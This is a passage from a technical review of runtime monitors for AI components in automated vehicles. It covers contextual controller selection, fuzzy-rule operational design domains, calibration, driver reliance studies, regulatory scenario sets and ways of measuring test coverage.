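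The example shows that simulation can reveal a failure condition the monitor's designers had overlooked. The paper illustrates its results with individual runs and gives no miss or false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell how accurate the monitor was.

### Choosing among controllers

A system with several learned controllers has another option besides the fallback. One controller may steer well at sunset and another in heavy rain. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, built a monitor that reads the current conditions, or context, and selects the controller least likely to break a safety rule. If even that controller is too likely to break the rule, the monitor switches to the fallback. It estimates the probability for controller c in context ξ as

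P( violation | c, ξ ) = σ( θ_c · ξ ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here ξ is a list of numbers describing the context, θ_c is a list of weights for that controller, and σ turns any number into a probability.

The team treats learning the weights as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, sees the result of that option only, and has to find out which is best in each context. Here the options are the controllers. In each round, the learner picks the controller and context for which its estimates are most uncertain, runs a simulation, and records whether the car broke the rule. It then uses the accumulated results to update the weights.

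#### What the guarantee assumes

The paper proves an upper limit on the monitor's regret. Regret is the difference, in the worst context, between the violation probability of the controller the monitor selects and that of the controller the best possible monitor would select. With high probability, the regret after T rounds is at most a constant times log(T)/√T, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 rounds lowers the limit by about 40%.

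The proof assumes that contexts and weights stay within fixed bounds and that the formula above describes the true violation probabilities. The second assumption is hard to satisfy. Suppose a controller fails 1% of the time in clear daylight, and rain and darkness each double the odds of failure. If rain and darkness are separate features, the formula must put the failure probability in night rain at about 4%, even if the true figure is 30%. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues note that a neural network could first combine the features, but the formula would still have to hold for the combined features.

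Regret also compares the monitor only with the best monitor of the same form. If every controller fails in fog, a monitor that selects the least bad one has zero regret, and safety then depends on switching to the fallback.

#### The two driving studies

Both studies used the CARLA simulator. In the first, the car had to stay in its lane. Each context was defined by one of 14 combinations of weather and time of day, one of two road types and one of five bands of distance to the car ahead, which gives 140 contexts. The second study added pedestrians and more traffic, and the car also had to avoid collisions. It had 700 contexts because it used separate distance bands for the nearest vehicle and the nearest pedestrian.

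In the main comparison, each monitor was trained for 1,000 rounds with 15 controllers and tested in 500 simulations. The monitors were compared with a weighted average of all the controllers' commands and with a "mixture of experts", a network that adjusts the weights to the context.

When each controller specialised in one context and the tests stayed within those contexts, a car using averaging broke the rule in more than half of the lane-keeping runs and almost 90% of the runs in traffic. Selecting one controller at a time, without using the fallback, raised the share of safe runs by around 30% (apparently percentage points). With the fallback and up to 30% false alarms allowed, the share reached at most 80% in lane keeping and 70% in traffic.

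The same specialised controllers did worse across the full range of contexts, many of which were absent from their training. Without the fallback, every method broke the rule in more than half of the runs, and the mixture of experts was slightly better than the monitor at lane keeping. The monitor did better than the mixture of experts when 5% false alarms were allowed.

There was less to gain from choosing between the controllers when they had been trained on all contexts. In lane keeping, averaging was slightly safer than the monitor until the monitor could use the fallback with a false-alarm rate of at least 10%. In traffic, the monitor did better than both alternatives after the team retrained the controllers on more data.

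These results support choosing controllers by context when the controllers have different strengths, but they are weaker evidence that the monitor can recognise unreliable conditions. Any monitor can improve safety by using a safe fallback more often, and the comparison includes no baseline that switches equally often but at random. At the best setting with specialised controllers, one lane-keeping run in five still broke the rule. The published figures are averages over all contexts, so readers cannot tell whether the remaining violations were concentrated in a few of them.

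### What the monitor can observe

If a condition causes failures but no on-board sensor can detect it, the monitor has to rely on something related to it. Take a car that cannot sense ice until its wheels slip, but has a thermometer. Suppose that 5% of roads are icy when the temperature is near freezing, and that the controller fails on 60% of icy roads and 1% of others. Then

P( failure | near freezing ) = 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

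With a limit of 10%, the monitor raises no alarm, although the controller fails on most icy roads. A lower limit would trigger an alarm on every near-freezing road, and 95% of those roads have no ice. The remaining options are a better sensor or an ODD that excludes such temperatures.

A test has to give the monitor only the information it will have in operation. This is easy to get wrong in simulation, where exact values are available for everything. In the traffic study by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, the context includes the distance to the nearest visible pedestrian. A real car would have to measure that distance, and if its detector missed the pedestrian, the monitor would select a controller for an empty road. The TaxiNet monitor would need a runway map or a separate detector to locate skid marks on a real runway. An evaluator can replace the simulator's exact values with the output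 of the sensors and software the vehicle will carry, including their errors and delays.

A monitor should not use signals that may be unreliable in the conditions it has to recognise, even if those signals are available. For this reason, Torfah and colleagues suggest judging TaxiNet by weather and time of day, and leaving out the camera image and the network's own output. FSD faces a similar difficulty, since Tesla moved away from radar in 2021 and the system now relies on cameras to perceive the road. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the regulator NHTSA asks Tesla which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Developers of any condition monitor should be able to answer that question.

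### A test design for conditions

Many evaluations split their frames at random between training and testing. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the test set contains almost the same images of, for example, night rain as the training set. Holding out whole conditions avoids this. The evaluator removes all night-rain images from the monitor's training data, tests the monitor on them, and repeats the procedure for every other condition. Official scenario catalogues can supply some of these conditions.

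An evaluation should hold out conditions from the monitor's training data as well as the component's. In the study by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, the specialised controllers had no training data for many contexts, but the team trained the monitors on the full range. The results therefore do not show how a monitor responds to a condition that is new to it.

#### Results for each condition

The next table extends the earlier lane-detector example to 10,000 stretches of driving. All the numbers are invented.

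| Condition | Stretches | Failures | Misses | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 6,000 | 120 | 4 | 60 | 97% |
| Clear night | 2,000 | 100 | 4 | 40 | 96% |
| Daytime rain | 1,500 | 100 | 4 | 45 | 96% |
| Night rain | 500 | 60 | 48 | 5 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 380 | 60 | 150 | 84% |

The monitor is right on 97.9% of all stretches, but 48 of its 60 misses occur in night rain, which makes up only 5% of the driving. When the monitor raises no alarm, the detector fails on about one in ten stretches in night rain, compared with about one in 750 in the other conditions.

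Suppose the team changes the monitor so that it raises an alarm throughout night rain. Misses fall from 60 to 12, but false alarms rise from 150 to 585 and accuracy drops to 94.0%. The monitor looks worse because an alarm counts as false in the table whenever the individual output was correct. If alarms are judged by condition instead, every alarm in night rain is correct, because the failure probability of 12% is above the limit. Evaluators have to state which definition of a false alarm they use.

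NHTSA's request also requires Tesla to report FSD's maximum detection distance, maximum classification distance and accuracy in measuring relative speed, with separate results for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla has to state the level at which it took the measurements.

Evaluators can break results down by condition only if the test records identify the conditions. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from searching uniformly for crashes with FSD engaged, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting.

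#### Combinations, transitions and delay

The tests should also cover combinations of conditions, but testing every one soon becomes impractical. Torfah and colleagues counted 6,144 combinations for TaxiNet, using fairly coarse categories for time of day, clouds, rain, starting position and skid marks. Evaluators can start with pairs that the hazard analysis identifies as dangerous, such as low sun on a wet road.

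Real conditions also change gradually, and a monitor that distinguishes clear air from dense fog may respond late as fog thickens. To measure the delay, the evaluator first runs the component at several fixed levels of visibility and finds the level at which its failure probability exceeds the limit. Suppose this is 150 metres, and in a second test visibility falls steadily from 500 to 50 metres over a minute. If the alarm comes when visibility reaches 120 metres, the monitor is four seconds late, and a car at 30 metres per second has travelled 120 metres while the component was unreliable. The evaluator should also run the test in reverse, to check that the monitor doesn't switch repeatedly between the component and the fallback near the boundary.

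NHTSA asks Tesla to report each part of the delay separately, including the time from when an obscurity first comes into view until the system detects it, from detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement. A single total would not show whether slow detection or a late warning had used up the driver's time. The monitor's design can also add to the delay. For example, the second TaxiNet monitor raised its alarm only after ten time steps on skid marks.

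### What a demonstration leaves unproved

Many monitors have undergone only a few staged demonstrations. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) presents a design with two monitors for a car's perception. The Function Monitor compares the objects that several AI models report within a safety zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering and braking distance. If the models disagree by more than the hazard analysis allows, a voting mechanism should exclude the inconsistent ones. The Anomaly Monitor checks for objects or behaviour unlike the training data. If it finds any, the car should switch to a simpler perception method that groups laser-scanner points and classifies each group by shape.

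The team tested each monitor in a separate scene in a car park, using a Volkswagen ID.3. For the Function Monitor, they put a box in the vehicle's path with a picture of a car on it. The camera model detected a truck, the laser-scanner model detected no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. For the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unusual posture and triggered a stop. After the team retrained the perception model on the recorded scene, the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

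The scenes show that both monitors run on a real car and can trigger a stop. They give no miss rate, and they give no false-alarm rate because they include no period of ordinary driving. The test of the Function Monitor used only two models, so there was no majority when they disagreed, and the test could not show whether voting excludes the model that is wrong. The monitors ran separately, so the scenes also do not show what happens when only one raises an alarm, or when both do but call for different responses. Aslam and colleagues state that they have not yet validated the switch to the simpler perception method, and they plan quantitative tests on public roads.

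In the second run with the person on the ground, the alarm disappeared, but the paper does not report whether the car then braked for the person in the normal way. The run also reused the kind of scene on which the team had just retrained the model. A different person, lying at another angle or in poor light, would be a better test of whether the model had learned to recognise people on the ground.

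## Can people understand when the component and its monitor can be relied on?

People need different explanations of a monitored system, depending on their job. A driver or other operator who gets an alarm needs to know why the monitor raised it, in a few words such as "camera view too dark", because they may have only seconds to respond. The engineer who defines the operational design domain (ODD) needs to know under which conditions the component is reliable. An assessor, who decides whether to approve the system, also needs to know how far to trust the monitor, including how often it misses failures.

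A good answer to one of these questions may not help answer the others. For example, "camera view too dark" can be the correct explanation for an alarm even if the monitor misses most failures. The assessor's question is especially hard to answer if the monitor is also a neural network. *Explainable runtime monitoring*, a page from a European robotics project, points out that using a second AI system to check the first makes the whole system harder to understand.

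### A monitor made of readable rules

Salvi and colleagues designed their fuzzy-rule monitor mainly to answer the engineer's question. It uses eight properties of the conditions and no information from inside the detector. Three are labels for the weather, scene type and time of day, two are yes-or-no flags for blur and low contrast, and three are numerical scores for brightness, clearness and contrast.

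The detector was YOLOv5x6, a publicly available pre-trained network, and the images came from BDD100k, a large collection of driving photographs. The team started with 10,000 images, removed those with undefined labels, and used 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation. They ran the detector on every image and recorded a failure if it missed an object.

The learning method takes the training images one at a time and sorts them into groups with similar conditions. For each image, it predicts whether the detector failed, then checks the prediction and learns from the result. If the image resembles an existing group, it joins that group and shifts the group's average. Otherwise, it starts a new group. The method also merges or removes groups as it runs. Each group's average is its prototype, which the team illustrates with a representative photograph. Engineers can also supply prototypes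 at the start.

An image can belong partly to several groups, which is why the rules are called fuzzy. Its membership of a group is

membership = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

where d is the distance between the image's conditions and the prototype, and σ measures how widely the group is spread. Membership is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.1 at 3σ. Each group has one rule: if the conditions resemble the prototype, then the failure score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the eight conditions. The "if" part is easy to understand because a photograph can represent it. The "then" part is a list of nine numbers, which few people could interpret at a glance.

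#### From rules to an operational design domain

Training produced ten groups. The rules predicted reliable detection in eight of them and unreliable detection in the other two, which the team excluded. They then wrote an ODD statement in the format of ISO 34503, an international standard for describing where an automated vehicle is meant to operate. In plain words, it reads:

- Include clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather.
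- Include city streets and highways.
- Include daytime, dawn or dusk, and night.
- Exclude clear nights on city streets with brightness 18.167, contrast 2.18 and clearness 0.12.
- Exclude overcast days on city streets with brightness 111.2, contrast 3.284 and clearness 0.48.

A safety engineer can read this statement and challenge it, which would be much harder with a set of neuron activations. For example, the engineer could object that it lists weather, scenes and times separately, so it permits snow on a highway at night even if no group represents that combination.

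The exclusions are too narrow if taken literally, because hardly any image will have exactly those three values. Membership falls gradually with distance from the prototype and never reaches zero, so an engineer still has to decide how close an image must be to be excluded. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one prototype may represent its group poorly, and they rely on the runtime monitor to catch unreliable conditions that the statement does not exclude.

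#### The assurance case

The team also used the groups in an assurance case about rear-end collisions with stopped cars. It follows a published template that connects a component's error rate to a safety goal for the whole vehicle. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

hazard rate = crash probability after a miss × miss rate × encounters per frame

= 1.0 × 0.232 × 0.0022 ≈ 0.00051

The miss rate covers the eight remaining groups, weighted by how common they are, and includes an allowance for sampling error. The encounter rate assumes one stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, the vehicle travels 1.11 metres per frame, which gives 1.11 / 500, or about 0.0022 encounters per frame.

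The result is a bound of 5.1 hazardous events in 10,000 frames, or one every 196 seconds (about 2.2 km of driving). This figure is deliberately pessimistic because it treats every missed stopped car as a crash. A car that actually crashed this often would be useless, but a real crash would take 14 consecutive misses because the system's tracker bridges short gaps in detection.

If misses in successive frames were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in 760 million. But a detector that misses a car in one frame, perhaps because the street is dark, will probably miss it in the next frame too. The real crash probability therefore lies somewhere between these extremes. Estimating it would require video, because separate photographs don't show how long misses last.

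The assumption of one stopped car every 500 metres can also be too optimistic, since a car in a traffic jam meets far more. Salvi and colleagues expected the share of hazardous misses on validation images inside the ODD to stay within the bound. The 13 or so misses in the test are roughly 5 per 1,000 images, ten times the bound, probably because the photographs show a car directly ahead much more often than the assumed one frame in 450. An engineer would have to measure this rate on the roads where the vehicle will drive.

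The assurance case does not set an acceptable hazard rate, so a safety expert still has to choose one and compare it with the bound. It also assumes that the analysis covers every hazardous miss involving a stopped car. The calculation does not include the runtime monitor, so an assessor would need separate evidence to judge how far to trust the monitor.

### What the benchmark supports

The results support the claim in the paper's abstract that the fuzzy monitor maintained availability, but not the claim that it increased safety more than state-of-the-art monitors did. The table gives Safety Gain (SG) and Availability Cost (AC) for all five monitors, on both of the team's counts.

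| Monitor | SG, all misses | AC, all misses | SG, hazardous misses | AC, hazardous misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.0 | 0.032 |

When all misses count, random alarms have the highest Safety Gain and the fuzzy monitor has the lowest. Random alarms also reduce availability the most, so they are hardly a good monitor. When only hazardous misses count, the neural network has the highest Safety Gain, although the paper's text says Gaussian naive Bayes does. The network's gain came from raising alarms on more than three quarters of the images.

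Small differences between the rows mean little, because the monitors' totals of Safety Gain and Residual Hazard do not match.

The team argues that the restricted ODD left little to gain. This is a reasonable defence of the fuzzy monitor's score of zero on hazardous misses, since there were so few of them. It is much weaker for misses in general, where the monitor removed only about 4% of the total and left a Residual Hazard of 0.397, so there was much more it could have caught.

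### Checking an explanation against failures

Evaluators can test an explanation of where a component is reliable by checking whether the component fails less often in the conditions labelled reliable. In this case, the detector missed at least one object in about 40% of images inside the ODD. Many of these misses may be harmless, such as a distant parked car, but an engineer would be wrong to read "reliable" as "rarely misses anything".

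It would be better to give each group's failure rate, the number of images it is based on and a margin of error. Salvi and colleagues provide formulas for the rate and the margin, but publish only a combined rate for the eight groups. An evaluator could calculate the rates for all ten groups on new images and check whether the two excluded groups are the worst.

Explanations should also be stable, so two nearly identical images should get the same explanation unless reliability really differs between them. To test this, an evaluator can take neighbouring video frames, or change an image's brightness in small steps, and count how often the matching rule changes while the failure rate stays the same. If the rules are learned one image at a time, the evaluator can also repeat the training with the images in a different order, because the order may affect which groups form.

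Stability tests can show that the explanation emphasises the wrong condition. The prototypes of the two excluded groups differ by 93 in brightness, 1.1 in contrast and 0.36 in clearness. Unless the developers rescale these scores, brightness accounts for more than 99.9% of the squared distance between the prototypes across the three scores. In that case, the rule would include contrast and clearness even though they had almost no influence on the grouping.

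### Attention maps as alarm scores

Some monitors use explanation techniques without explaining anything to people. An early example is *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), which monitors a network that steers a simulated car. It uses attention maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence the network's output. In normal driving, the highlights were mostly on the edges of the lane, but before a failure they often spread into the background.

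Engineers usually look at such maps to see what a network is responding to. ThirdEye instead converts each map into a score. One version takes the map's average intensity, another takes the change from the previous map, and a third measures how badly a separate network reconstructs the map. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest score in a short period exceeds a threshold, which is set to allow 5% false alarms in normal conditions.

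The first two versions discard most of what a person would learn from the map, so the driver would get a warning without a reason. If the highlights moved from the lane to the trees without changing in total intensity, the average would stay the same and the paper's formula would give a change of zero.

In tests with 349 failures, the version of ThirdEye based on changes in attention maps warned before 99% of them, with 44% precision. It scored 85 on F3, a 0-to-100 measure that combines recall and precision but gives recall much more weight. SelfOracle, an older monitor that reads only the camera image, scored 57. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reported the opposite order, with ThirdEye at 66 and SelfOracle at 75. It used 265 failures and matched the warning period to each recording's actual frame rate. Groups of networks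 that used their disagreement as the alarm signal scored 90 to 94. Attention maps may still help engineers investigate a failure, but these results give little reason to prefer them as an alarm signal.

### Calibration of stated confidence

A monitor can report a probability of failure instead of a bare alarm. The probability is calibrated if it matches how often failures occur: of all the frames given a 10% chance of failure, the component should fail on about 10%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the frames into bins by stated probability and calculate

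ECE = sum over bins of (share of frames in the bin) × |observed failure rate − stated probability|

Suppose a monitor gives 800 frames a 5% chance of failure and 200 frames a 40% chance. The component fails on 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual failure rates weighted by group size, is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. Evaluators should also report each group's results separately, because this average doesn't show that failures were twice as common as predicted in the group the monitor rated safer.

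A calibrated monitor can still be bad at finding failures. The component in the example fails on 14% of all frames, so a monitor that gave every frame a 14% chance of failure would have an ECE of zero but could not identify which frames were more likely to fail. A monitor can also be calibrated overall but greatly underestimate the chance of failure in night rain, if it overestimates it elsewhere. The calibration test therefore needs the same breakdown by condition as the accuracy tests.

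#### How people read the numbers

Even a calibrated probability may not lead to the right decision. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 people forecasts from a rain-prediction network and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Recalibrating the network cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone did not bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts.

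The correlation rose significantly when the team also adjusted the displayed numbers for the way people perceive probabilities. They used a formula from prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks:

perceived probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.71

By this formula, people respond to a stated 5% as if it were about 11%, and to a stated 90% as if it were about 79%. The adjusted display therefore shows a true probability of 79% as a higher number. This may help an operator, but the displayed numbers are no longer calibrated, so an engineer or assessor should get the original probabilities. People's stated trust did not differ between the methods, which suggests that asking people whether they trust a monitor is a poor substitute for observing their decisions.

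People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated system if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and after each of 50 trials told them whether it was. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern.

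Drivers have much less chance to learn than the participants in the experiment, where the AI was wrong half the time. A car's perception should fail rarely, and a driver may never find out that the system missed something harmless. Developers should therefore correct the monitor's probabilities before deployment instead of relying on users to do so.

### Do people make better decisions?

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance and under-reliance in cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's recommendation. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people then adopt, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones that they reject. For a driver, the equivalents are leaving a failing system in control and taking over from one that is working. An evaluation needs both measures, because an explanation that frightened drivers into taking over every time would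 eliminate over-reliance but maximize under-reliance.

Explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although they had become more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so accepting its answers would probably have worked better. According to the literature review in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that show where and why an AI might fail improve people's reliance more than general accounts of its reasoning. This favours an explanation such as "often misses cars on dark streets" over a description of the features that triggered an alarm.

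*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a simulated driving study with 232 participants in which an automated vehicle sometimes explained itself incorrectly. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) reports that these errors reduced people's comfort, their willingness to rely on the vehicle and their confidence in its driving. The effect was stronger when the vehicle misdescribed both its action and the reason for it. A monitor that gives a wrong reason for a correct alarm might lead drivers to ignore the next alarm.

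#### When no alarm comes

Explanations matter most when the monitor misses a failure and the driver has to notice it unaided. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver experienced six failures without an alarm, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. A windscreen display showed the system's planned path, boxes around the objects it had detected, both or neither. During a failure, the hazard had no box around it, or the planned path ran straight through the hazard.

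The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation, as measured by a questionnaire. Showing the planned path raised trust by 16 points compared with no display, and showing both raised it by 21 (ratings ranged from 0 to 91). But the system was failing in every one of these events, so the extra trust was unwarranted.

Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events analysed, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on success. The team did find an indirect effect, in which all three displays were associated with greater awareness, and greater awareness with successful takeovers. However, drivers answered the questionnaire after each event, so having just avoided a crash may have led some to rate their awareness more highly. With only 12 drivers per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate direct effect.

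A similar experiment could test the explanations of a real monitor. One group of drivers would get alarms alone and another would get alarms with explanations. The drives would need to include correct alarms, false alarms and misses, as well as long periods of normal operation to measure under-reliance. A test for engineers could use the rules themselves. Researchers would show engineers the prototypes and failure rates, ask which conditions they would exclude from the ODD, and compare their choices with failures on images that neither they nor the monitor had seen.

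## Which recognised scenarios should the tests cover before deployment?

A developer who chooses the test scenarios can leave out those the monitor handles badly. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of failures in eight types of traffic situation but only 20% in two others, and each type produces the same number of failures. Testing only the first eight types would give a detection rate of 95%, while testing all ten would give 80%. Developers may omit scenarios unintentionally, because they tend to test the situations they had in mind when they designed the monitor. A scenario set from an outside body lets anyone find such gaps by comparing the tests with the set.

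### The main sets and their legal force

The oldest of the main scenario sets for road vehicles is the pre-crash typology that the US regulator NHTSA published in 2007. It sorts police-reported crashes into 37 types by what happened just before the impact, such as a vehicle stopping ahead. It is a research classification with no legal force, and it does not cover monitors.

ISO 34503 and ISO 34502 are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. ISO 34503, whose format Salvi and colleagues used for their ODD statement, provides a vocabulary for describing conditions but does not list situations to test. ISO 34502 provides a framework for deriving critical scenarios and evaluating a system against them. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes ISO 34502 as guidance for product development that applies only to limited-access highways. ISO 34502 excludes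 the human-machine interface, so it does not cover whether a driver would understand a monitor's alarm.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, is binding law in the countries that apply it, including those of the EU. Its scenarios include lane changes and pedestrians crossing a motorway. It also requires the vehicle to check that the driver is available to take over, but this check monitors the driver rather than the AI.

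The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. Its minimum set of test scenarios includes lane changes, turning and crossing, emergency manoeuvres, motorway entry and exit, toll stations and automated parking. Manufacturers must use every scenario relevant to their ODD. Some scenarios have numerical requirements. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The regulation is in force and was amended in March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment added rules for automated valet parking and removed limits on the number of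 vehicles.

The EU regulation requires the driving system to do what a monitor usually does, although it does not prescribe a separate monitor. The system has to recognise the limits of its ODD, diagnose its own faults, and judge whether it can still carry out the whole driving task. If it can't, it has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The manufacturer must also list the parameters that the system monitors and the warning it gives for each failure condition.

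UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. One version, UN Regulation 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026). A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to enter into force in January 2027, so it does not yet bind any manufacturer. The other version belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in that agreement decides through its own national process whether to adopt all, part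 or none of the rules.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (an assurance case for the vehicle) and in-service monitoring. In-service monitoring means collecting data on vehicles already in use, which is different from runtime monitoring. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) is more relevant to runtime monitors because it would have manufacturers describe how the system responds to failures, including its fallback.

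The UN rules therefore leave much of the choice of scenarios to the developer. Manufacturers must explain how they selected scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations. Under proposed guidance published by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors would vary the tested scenarios to check whether the manufacturer's evidence is representative. For example, they could change the starting conditions, or test at the edge of the ODD or outside it. These variations also help expose a monitor that its developer has tuned to a published list of scenarios.

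China has its own mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### From a description to a test case

Most entries in these sets are too general to run as tests. Engineers turn them into tests in three steps. A functional scenario describes a situation in words. A logical scenario names the parameters that can vary and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes a value for every parameter, so that a simulator or a test track can reproduce it.

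The EU regulation lists "lead vehicle stopped" as an event and "decelerate, stop" as the response, which together form a functional scenario. The table gives a logical version, with illustrative ranges and five test values for each parameter.

| Parameter | Test values |
|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 km/h |
| Distance at which the stopped vehicle comes into view | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 m |
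| Sideways offset of the stopped vehicle | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 m |
| Light | daylight, low sun, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Weather | dry, light rain, heavy rain, snow, light fog |
| Stopped vehicle | car, van, lorry, bus, motorcycle |

The manufacturer has to support its ranges with evidence, such as recorded driving or accident data. For critical scenarios, the regulation advises against using only values already in databases, because the tests would then repeat only what has already happened.

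One concrete scenario is a car in the middle of the lane on a dry, unlit road at night, which comes into view 40 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 50 km/h. The evaluator then has to know whether braking could avoid a collision. The regulation gives a formula for vehicles that cut in, which works equally well for a stopped car:

shortest avoidable time to collision = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

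Here v is the closing speed, β is the maximum deceleration (6 m/s²), ρ is the delay before braking starts (0.1 s), and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 s). At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the result is 1.16 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres. If a car comes into view at 40 metres, the detector therefore has about 1.5 seconds to detect it, and the monitor has the same time to identify a detector failure.

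At 60 km/h the same calculation gives a stopping distance of 27 metres, so the car cannot stop for a vehicle that appears 20 metres away. The tests should still include such cases, because early braking makes the crash less severe. But the evaluator should report them separately, since even a perfect monitor could not prevent the collision.

### Measuring coverage

The simplest coverage measure is the share of scenario types that the tests include. The EU regulation's example table lists 26 interactions with vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals, debris and other objects, so a team that tests 13 of them has covered half. This measure is easy to satisfy because a single run with a stopped car in bright daylight counts as covering "lead vehicle stopped".

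A stricter measure is the share of parameter combinations that the tests include. The six parameters in the stopped-vehicle table, with five values each, have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, which a simulator could manage. But a camera-based detector may also respond to the vehicle's colour and paint finish, the angle of the sun, the background, reflections on the road and dirt on the lens. Adding these six parameters gives 5¹², or about 244 million combinations, even though five values per parameter is still a coarse grid. At 20 seconds each, they would take one simulator 155 years. It would take a thousand simulators eight weeks to cover this one type of scenario. The French government's *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* also treats the number of manageable scenarios as limited, even in simulation.

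#### Pairwise coverage

Pairwise coverage is a compromise that requires every combination of values of any two parameters to occur in at least one test. For the original six parameters, with five values each, 25 tests are enough. They can be constructed by numbering each parameter's values from 0 to 4 and creating one test for each combination of a speed number a and a distance number b. The other four parameters get the remainders of a+b, a+2b, a+3b and a+4b after division by 5.

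For example, if a = 3 and b = 1, the automated car travels at 50 km/h and the stopped vehicle comes into view at 40 metres. The remaining numbers are 4, 0, 1 and 2, so the stopped vehicle is a lorry standing 1 metre to the side, in daylight and light rain. Each test contains 15 pairs of values, and the 25 tests together cover all 375 possible pairs exactly once.

Pairwise tests would include the night-rain condition in which the lane detector failed in the earlier example, but they are much less likely to catch failures that require three conditions at once. Any three parameters have 125 combinations of values, and the 25 tests cover only 25 of them. If the monitor misses failures only when a motorcycle stands on an unlit road in heavy rain, there is an 80% chance that the tests omit that combination. Each pair of values also occurs only once, which is far too few runs to estimate a miss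 rate.

#### Weighting by exposure

Testers can also weight coverage by how often each situation occurs on real roads. The next table uses invented figures for an ODD with four scenario types.

| Scenario type | Share of encounters | Share of expected harm | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle slows down | 70% | 20% | yes |
| Lead vehicle stopped | 24% | 25% | yes |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 5% | 25% | yes |
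| Pedestrian crosses outside a crosswalk | 1% | 30% | no |

The tests cover 75% of the types and 99% of encounters, but only 70% of the expected harm. Judged by exposure alone, they would seem nearly complete. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes risk as exposure multiplied by severity and notes that rare, severe events can matter as much as frequent, mild ones. Guidance from the French transport ministry, DGITM (2023), similarly accepts some rare scenarios because they are highly critical. Harm is harder to estimate than exposure, so evaluators should publish both sets of weights.

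The EU regulation allows assessors to set minimum coverage thresholds, but the clause gives no figures. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a rule that could guide the decision, which limits any claim about deployment to what its weakest necessary piece of evidence supports. Under this rule, 99% coverage of encounters could not make up for the missing pedestrian tests. The developer would have to run those tests or restrict the claim to roads without pedestrians.

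### Testing with the component failing and working

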